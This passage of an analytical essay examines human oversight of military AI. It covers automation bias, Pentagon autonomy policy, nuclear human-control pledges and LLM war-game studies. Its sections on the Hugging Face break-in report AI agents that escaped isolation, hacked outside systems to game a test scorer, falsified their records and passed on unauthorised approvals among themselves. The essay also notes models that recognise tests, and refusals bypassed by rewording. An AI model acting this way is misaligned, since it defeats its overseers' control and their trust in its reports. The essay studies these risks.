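In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge a satellite warning of a missile attack. He could check it against independent ground radars, he understood nuclear strategy well enough to doubt it, and it was his job to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov also knew new technology of this kind often failed. Even so, Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were 50/50. Another officer with the same evidence might have passed the warning on.

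Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had specified, without checking whether a new sensor was reliable. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, suggested that this fits older software better than language models, which contain a good deal of information about nuclear strategy and which developers can train to be cautious. She has a point, since a current model might well infer that five missiles make no sense as a first strike. But neither a model nor an officer could have determined from the satellite data alone whether the attack was real, so the radar data would still have mattered.

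The crews who operated American Patriot air-defence batteries during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 were worse placed. On 23 March one battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had the authority to hold fire, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not see the wider airspace and had little information that would have given them a reason to hold fire.

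On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery fired anyway because it was in automatic mode.

A person approved only the first shot, but both crews depended on the machine's classification. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later pointed out that with about 60 Patriot units in the field and 41,000 coalition flights, the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale, even a very rare fault is likely to kill someone, and ordinary testing may not find it. A test with no errors in 1,000 trials shows only that the error rate is probably below 0.3%, which would still allow almost 3,000 errors in a million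 observations.

### Faster AI, then better AI

Faster AI can give people either more or less time to make decisions. Scharre notes that leaders warned of a nuclear attack may have only minutes to respond, and that they have a reason to launch before incoming missiles destroy their own. AI that detected or confirmed a launch faster would give them more time. People have less time when the enemy's systems speed up too, which is how a flash war could start, or when AI produces more decisions than they can examine. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran. Examining each target for half an hour would take 170 hours a day, or about 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. Ten times as many targets would need more than 200 officers. A military could assign that many, but it would then need much of the staff that AI was supposed to save.

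A commander who receives satellite images, radio intercepts and patrol reports from separate offices can see when they disagree. If one AI system merges them into a single assessment, those disagreements may be lost without anyone noticing. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) adds that models which advise commanders may drift over time in ways their operators cannot detect. It also warns of brittleness, a rapid drop in performance when conditions differ from the training data.

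Enemies will also try to corrupt the information that human overseers rely on. According to Defense One (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Doubt may prompt leaders to check information more, but they need a trustworthy source to check it against.

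People lose skills when they stop practising, and some of the best evidence for this comes from medicine. A Polish study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 followed 19 experienced doctors whose clinics began using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before then, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. A few months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the drop. But these doctors still did many examinations unaided, whereas officers who never wrote a plan would get no such practice.

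Generals will probably keep the formal authority to overrule a military AI longer than the practical ability to do so, because militaries have little reason to take that authority away. A general who dislikes the AI's plan can use the staff's plan instead, but once the staff stops writing its own plans, rejecting the AI's means delaying the operation or improvising.

### Experiments on deference to AI

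Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's 2024 paper *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first choice, received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to take its advice. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate their own understanding. The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, so the results may not carry over to trained officers. They are still a warning for a department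 that has given generative AI to 1.7 million people in less than a year, because many of them will now know a little about it.

In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how a robot's advice affects decisions to kill. Participants saw a rapid series of images of enemies and civilians, then decided whether a target was an enemy and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

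Expertise helps people catch an AI's errors, but not reliably. The West Point cadets seemed to understand AI somewhat better than civilians did, but a good general understanding may not help someone spot a particular error. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to assess, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience assessed about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones got only about 20% right and the very experienced ones about 46%.

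### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

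American forces made plans to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials discovered the mistake and called off the operation. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

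The account comes entirely from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Other outlets repeated CNN's story without confirming it, and they differ on how the error came to light. The Jerusalem Post says a special operations analyst found that AI had generated the report, while The Straits Times says unnamed officials established that the chatbot was wrong.

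For people who doubt that oversight will hold, the important fact is that a chatbot's guess about a manifest became an intelligence report, which set an operation in motion before anyone found out where the claim had come from. Officials told CNN that parts of the government were using different AI tools under different safety standards, so a reader in one command may not know how an analyst in another works.

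People who trust oversight can answer that it worked, because someone caught the error during a war, before any American boarded the ship. How reassuring this is depends on why that person checked. If they merely happened to wonder about the report, only luck prevented the boarding. If it was a routine check that came late, the military could fix the timing by requiring a second source before forces move.

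One success is also weak evidence of how often people catch such errors, because an error that nobody catches may never make the news. If one false report a year gets as far as this one did, and officials catch 90% of them, the chance that at least one gets through in ten years is 65%. If they catch 99%, the chance is still about 10%.

### What the American directive requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that official policy does not require a human in the loop, although senior officers often talk as if it did. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because it does not define "appropriate", the department can accept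 automatic fire from a ship under missile attack and demand more human involvement elsewhere. Officials can also lower the standard without revising the directive.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials must verify that testing was realistic and that operators are trained to understand the system's limits and can switch it off. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms can require a new review. This requirement would be hard to meet if the department ever put new AI models into weapons every month.

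The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and the text sets no time limit on the waiver. The duties to test the weapon and to allow for human judgment still apply, but senior officials no longer have to confirm that anyone has carried them out.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how the review works in practice. At the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense inferred from an official statement that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for senior review, or any that did had received a waiver. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

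For AI used in command, the directive's exclusions matter more than its waiver. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, where Scharre expects automation to take over soonest. It also does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", which on a plain reading excludes software that analyses intelligence or drafts campaign plans. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and needs no senior review, if software finds and ranks the targets but an operator makes the final selection. The directive clearly did not cover the chatbot in the ship case, although the chatbot's error could have led to the use of force.

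Simmons-Edler and colleagues see this as a general weakness of oversight rules, because systems that advise commanders can influence lethal decisions without carrying them out. They want stricter oversight of any AI that contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if a person approves each decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly proposes treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update.

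The department may already be revising these definitions. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered it to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not seem to have published a new version.

In the memorandum, Trump told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that their AI is controllable, meaning that people can monitor what it does and correct it. He also ordered standard methods for testing AI and training in its limitations, both within 120 days. If these work, the people in charge will be more competent. But officials can cite the memorandum either to cut a slow test as an unnecessary barrier or to keep it as essential to control.

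Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the motive is clearly to protect commanders from a supplier who objects to a war. But a supplier that found a dangerous fault in its model would also be unable to shut the model down, and would have to persuade the government to act.

US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, warning that a hasty rewrite of the directive could lead to friendly fire. He asked how the new directive would prevent such incidents, including any caused by recommendations from AI decision-support systems. He also warned that an enemy might trick a poorly tested system into killing civilians in a country that hosts American bases, so that the country closes the bases. Ordinary testing could miss this danger.

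Congress could make some of the rules harder to change by putting them in law, since the department can rewrite its own directive but not a law. A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made their clearest promises of human control over nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). This was the two countries' first joint statement of that position, according to a White House briefing published by the American Presidency Project.

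The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements in support of human control from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It lists none from Israel or North Korea. The wording of the statements varies, and it determines which jobs a state could give to AI without breaking its word.

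| Statement | What stays with people | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical, and how far a person may rely on an AI's assessment |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, advice and the steps after the decision |
| US Congress, law for fiscal year 2025 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision | Warning and advice |
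| China, November 2025 | Ultimate responsibility, and control of all relevant weapons | Whether a person must approve each step |
| Russia, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgment | What makes a role decisive |
| Trump administration, May 2026 | A human in the loop for informing and carrying out the president's decisions | How much the human must check |

Petrov's job was to assess warnings, not to decide on a launch or carry one out. Under the wording that Biden and Xi agreed on, a state could replace him with AI and still keep its promise, because a leader would still decide whether to launch, even if no person had examined the warning. The American commitment to keep a human involved in "informing" the president does cover Petrov's job, but an officer who simply forwarded the AI's assessment might satisfy it.

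The Arms Control Association reports that the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major ones are not holding talks on how to apply or enforce the principle. Russia has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. The wording of the American directive shows that this objection is partly fair, but Russia's own phrase is no clearer.

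Experts disagree about the value of the 2024 statement. In War on the Rocks, Scharre and Michael Depp called it a "valuable first step" but said much work remained. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses it as "low-hanging fruit", arguing that leaders were never likely to hand over such a decision. If so, they gave up little by making the promise, and harder negotiations over warning systems and advice have yet to begin.

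### Checking an answer and judging a plan

Petrov and the officials who stopped the interception each faced a claim that people could check against another source. They could check the missile warning against ground radar and the report about the ship against the manifest. A person doesn't have to be cleverer than the AI to do this, so a clerk who can read a manifest could correct a system even if it plans better than any general.

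An officer can check some claims in an AI's campaign plan, such as how much fuel a division needs. But a plan can get every such detail right and still be a bad idea. To judge the whole plan, the officer has to predict how the enemy will respond and what will happen next, which the AI is supposed to do better than the officer.

Human supervisors may struggle to tell a military AI's good decisions from its mistakes. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol, and in the second game it made a move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. The move turned out to be excellent, and AlphaGo won the game. A human supervisor with a veto might well have blocked the move. The experts learned that they were wrong because the game ended within hours and the rules decided who had won, but outcomes in war are rarely so quick or clear.

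Experts can also miss weaknesses in a system that is better than they are. In 2023, researchers published an attack on KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. They found it by using another program to search for KataGo's weaknesses. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo. People had studied KataGo's games for years without exposing the flaw.

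As military AI becomes more accurate, officers have less reason to overrule it, even though it still makes mistakes. Suppose an officer and an AI each choose between two plans, one of which is right, and their mistakes are independent. The officer chooses correctly 70% of the time. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the officer is right in 61% of their disagreements, so overruling the AI usually helps. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the officer is right in only 11% of them. An officer who always overruled that AI would lose more battles than one who always deferred to it, so a sensible officer would stop overruling it, and its remaining errors would go through.

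A veto can still be valuable when one option is safe. An 11% chance that the AI is wrong is a good reason to delay an attack on a nuclear power if waiting would do little harm. To use a veto this way, an officer has to judge only how much harm waiting would do, not the whole plan. But earlier steps in the plan may have made waiting dangerous, for example by moving forces so far forward that they have to strike or risk destruction.

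A military could also ask a second AI to criticise the first one's plans. This would help most if the two had different weaknesses, but two versions of the same model would probably have similar ones. The check would also work only if the critic reported what it found, which depends on whether AI systems behave as their developers intend.

Exercise organisers could test how well officers judge AI plans by mixing flawed plans with good ones and counting how many flawed ones the officers reject. A poor result would be a clear warning, but a good one would prove less, because the organisers can only plant flaws they understand.

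## Whether the AI systems would behave as intended

An AI can fail its operators through poor judgement or misalignment. A planning system shows poor judgement if it recommends an attack because it misreads the enemy. It is misaligned if its training rewarded plans that looked finished and, as a result, it reports checking a plan that it never checked. An officer can correct poor judgement with better information, but a misaligned system may corrupt that information. Loss of control in the strong sense requires misalignment, which is the fourth claim in the case for catastrophe. The best-known experiments on language models in war test the models' judgement.

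### War games between language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulated conflicts. In each simulation, one model played eight fictional nations over 14 days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran each starting scenario ten times and scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

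All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a clear de-escalation over the 14 days. In a scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. One of the five, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, launched a nuclear attack in about 7% of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1 to 0.2% of their actions, and the standard GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did.

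Newer models used nuclear weapons much more readily in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. Their 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

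In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. This figure counts games, not decisions, but it is the source of the often-repeated claim that language models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the game, to imitate accidents, sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing.

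GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in open-ended games and every time in games with a deadline, and its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. The two kinds of game also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a tester who had tried only open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 to be the cautious model.

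*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, tested eight models with single questions instead of playing out a crisis. It used 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, while nuclear threats made up 8 to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

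GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models cannot explain why it looks so much more dangerous in Payne's, where it used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. Part of the gap arises because each game gives a model many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and at that length a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28% of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game's design.

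### From a game to a command post

Payne's rules encouraged boldness. Every game had a winner, even after nuclear strikes, while a real nuclear exchange might leave none. In some scenarios, a player's instructions included a warning that its opportunity "may not come again", and Claude cited this as a reason to press its advantage. A military headquarters would give its AI different instructions, along with intelligence reports and rules of engagement, and officers would read its advice before acting on it.

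Modest changes in set-up can make a model escalate much less. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a simplified version of Rivera's game with one small model. Its average escalation score fell by 57% when they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, and by 48% when they cut the randomness of its answers almost to zero. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

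That conclusion goes further than their experiment, which did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A model could avoid escalation by conceding everything, which would make it of little use to a commander. Wording can also push a model toward escalation. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, another Chinese model. The other five models showed no significant change. In a real crisis, a staff officer might type the same sentences because they were true.

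Even the language of a question can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which two fictional nations compete for a resource and only one has nuclear weapons. With everything else held the same, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to a summary by Jensen and colleagues. The study also found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was framed as a move in an academic game. War games may therefore exaggerate how readily a model would recommend a real strike, but an officer could also get around a refusal by rewording the question.

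The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the escalation questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation, with no sign that the next run might contradict it. Consistency does not make a model safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

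Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people answer the same questions, so it is hard to say whether the models are more warlike than officers would be. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive. The games are poor evidence of how often an AI in a command post would recommend nuclear use, but better evidence that its advice can depend on a deadline, a single sentence or chance. Staff can easily check for this by asking the same question several times in different words.

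A model can give poor or unstable advice without being misaligned. Claude often deceived its opponents in Payne's games. At low stakes it did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels of escalation it usually went further than it had said it would. The rules allowed bluffing, so the deception was good play. The games did not test whether a model that deceives an enemy for its user would also deceive the user.

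### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including a research model it did not plan to release, could attack software. It ran many copies of each model as separate agents, and intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

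OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI to read the large amount of material.

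The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they had read a description of the test online and expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the agents could have passed days earlier.

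Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then joined it, while others refused. Many agents looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained such falsifications, all of them small. For a military, this is the most important part of the incident, because investigators would need accurate records to find out why an AI had failed.

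OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also alerted the company on 27 June. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

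The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products because the company wanted to measure everything they could do. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. The company also says its system for monitoring models' reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

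Other companies' models have done similar things on a smaller scale. OpenAI says that, in a cyber test, Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 cases of models going beyond the systems they had permission to attack. Two involved an OpenAI model and 17 involved models from another laboratory.

### Cheating and recognising tests

AI systems also cheat on tests that don't involve hacking. OpenAI describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package. It found a flaw in the test, copied the original package and received a high reward, although its written reasoning included the question of whether this was allowed. Most cheating is simpler, such as finding the answers on a public website, but OpenAI says cheating has become more complex as models have become more capable.

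An agent that cheated in only 1% of tasks would still have about a 63% chance of cheating at least once if a headquarters gave it 100 tasks. It might cheat less in ordinary staff work than in a test, since people who test for cheating usually create an opportunity for it.

A low rate of cheating in tests is also hard to trust if a model can tell it is being tested. Models sometimes remark in their reasoning that someone is evaluating them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned at length about how their scorer worked. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and never cheats in those, but cheats in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. Its measured rate would be 1%, a tenth of its rate in real work. These numbers are invented, but a low measured rate alone could not rule out such behaviour.

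Developers can slow down when their models misbehave. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was holding off on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it gathered more evidence of alignment. However, it made that decision after a break-in rather than a routine test. A military that adopts each new model within 30 days would have little time to gather such evidence itself.

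### Teams of agents

A military command system would probably use many agents at once, for example one to read intelligence, one to plan supplies and one to match targets with weapons. The break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of what such a group can achieve and how it can go wrong. The agents divided the work among themselves, and METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone. But according to OpenAI, they did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them.

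One agent, for example, stopped because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and it carried on. Neither OpenAI nor anyone else had authorised the second agent to approve anything. Agents also sometimes restrained one another. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea.

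The agents also formed their own hierarchy. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work further down. METR followed 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that came from this coordinator. An officer who reviewed any one of those 9 would have seen it follow an instruction from another agent, and would have had to trace the instruction back through the whole group to discover that it did not come from a human.

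### What military use adds

Armed forces would want AI that can mislead an enemy, hide its own plans and break into networks. Skills like these can spread beyond the situations in which developers teach them. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages began because it had trained agents to work together on other tasks, and that the agents then did so without permission. It also found that a training run that contributed to the research model reinforced cheating, which grew more common during the run. An AI trained to deceive enemy commanders might similarly start to mislead its own. No public experiment seems to have tested this on a military system.

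Military users may also have to remove the safeguards in commercial models, because a targeting staff can't use a model that refuses to plan an attack. OpenAI reduced its safeguards for a few weeks of testing, but a military cyber unit would want its models' full capabilities in every operation. It would then need other ways to achieve the hundredfold improvement that OpenAI got from the safeguards in its products.

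Secrecy makes faults harder for outsiders to find. METR could investigate the break-in because OpenAI gave METR's staff access and about 1,300 transcripts. Few independent researchers could get similar access to a classified network. METR says a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commander at war would find it hard to suspend a system for that long.

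Enemies will try to turn the systems against their owners. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that clever inputs can manipulate frontier models. In a team of agents that accept instructions from one another, an enemy might only need to insert a message that looks like an approval. The headquarters would then have lost control of its system, even though the unwanted behaviour served the enemy's purposes instead of the AI's own.

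A military also has few chances to watch its AI in a real war, and exercises are a weak substitute if the model can recognise them, because it may behave differently in wartime. Fixed dates, safety rules or simulated casualties could each reveal an exercise to the model, even if nobody intended them to.

Some researchers worry more about cyber weapons than about robots. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* argues that a robot outside human control resembles an industrial accident because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas software can copy itself and keep operating. The paper also argues that states have reasons to field cyber agents before fully testing them, because the threat of attacks on power and water supplies could deter enemies. A smaller country without nuclear weapons might want a system that retaliates automatically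 if an attack cuts off its leaders.

Kempkey and colleagues point out that war could also push armed forces toward less aligned systems if safety measures made systems much slower or less capable. Commanders' preference for predictable systems would work against this. In a long war, a weakened state might use AI to do the work of officers and officials it has lost.

### Shortcuts or a bid for power

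Researchers distinguish two kinds of misalignment that could explain conduct like that of OpenAI's agents. In the first, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls specification gaming, a system takes shortcuts that satisfy its instructions as written but violate what people meant by them. In the second, a "treacherous turn", a system appears aligned during training but reveals different priorities once it is in use and capable enough. Such a system could seek power over its operators.

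Sceptics can make a good case that the break-in was only a shortcut. The agents were trying to raise their test score, many of their tasks were impossible, and the usual safeguards were off. Some agents refused to join, and those that joined often interfered with each other. People eventually discovered the activity and stopped it. Nothing OpenAI or METR published suggests that the agents planned anything beyond the test.

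The shortcut involved a lot of power, which is a difficulty for sceptics. In pursuit of a score, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which one of the investigators wrote in a personal capacity, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. A military AI system could do great harm without any ambition to rule. For example, if a commander judged a logistics AI by how quickly it delivered ammunition, it might take over another unit's network to speed up deliveries, and that unit would lose control of its network whatever the AI's reason.

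The two explanations still lead to different forecasts. If the problem is shortcuts, better tasks and training should reduce it as developers learn, but if models have hidden aims, the same training might only teach them to conceal those aims. Several tests could help tell the explanations apart.

| Test | Result if the cause is shortcuts | Result if the model has hidden aims |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents an approved way to abandon an impossible task | Most misconduct stops | Misconduct continues |
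| Stop rewarding the misconduct in training | It fades, including in new situations | It fades in tests but returns elsewhere |
| Offer access that is of no use for the task | Agents ignore it | Agents take it and try to keep it |
| Order agents to stop when finishing would earn them nothing | They stop | They delay, hide or copy themselves |

OpenAI has begun something close to the first test by training models to recognise broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely. If similar incidents become rare even in difficult tests with few safeguards, the sceptical explanation will look much stronger.

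Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work would be less conclusive, because a model that only seeks high scores also has a reason to behave well when it expects to be graded. Worse conduct in real work would show that the tests were unreliable, but not why. The most informative cases would be those where misconduct brought the model no reward and it had no sign that anyone was watching.

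## Whether a rival is racing and what a lead would bring

If AI systems cheat on tests and falsify records, a military has good reason to wait before relying on them. How long it can safely wait depends on its rivals. People who argue for hurrying usually assume that China is trying to reach AGI first and that whoever gets there first could dominate everyone else.

### Why China's intentions matter

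People who favour racing often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this view, illustrate it with scores. Each country scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. On these scores, the United States does better by racing whether China races (2 rather than 0) or holds back (4 rather than 3), so evidence about Chinese intentions would not change its best choice.

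Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead. Each side would most like both to hold back, and races only for fear that the other will. Racing is less attractive in this game because even the winner risks a great-power war, loss of control and damage to democracy at home. If mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3, with the other scores unchanged, the United States does better by holding back when it thinks the chance that China is racing is below one in three. A mistaken belief that China is racing could therefore start a race that neither side wanted.

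### Signs of a race to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks Americans have made this mistake. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues see no similar effort by China, at least in public, and none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They say much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

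What Chinese leaders and companies do is better evidence of a race than the motives of those who say there is one. Helen Toner, who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that she saw little sign that China's leaders expected AGI soon. Scepticism remains common in China. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an article by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argues that AI has done little for productivity outside the technology industry. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

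Chinese companies have become more ambitious since Toner spoke. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. A company with those beliefs has good commercial reasons to compete, but no reason to think that the first to build AGI would rule the world.

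Chinese models are also close behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Toner had estimated a gap of nine months or more in 2025. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), a Chinese commentary on world AI, also describes a narrowing gap. Raschka's comparison leaves out the stronger models that American companies have not released. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

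A small gap between rivals is weak evidence that the one behind is racing, since a company can stay close by copying what works. Leading Chinese companies also let anyone download their models. A government that expected the first AGI to bring world domination would probably not allow that for long.

### Signs of a race to adopt military AI

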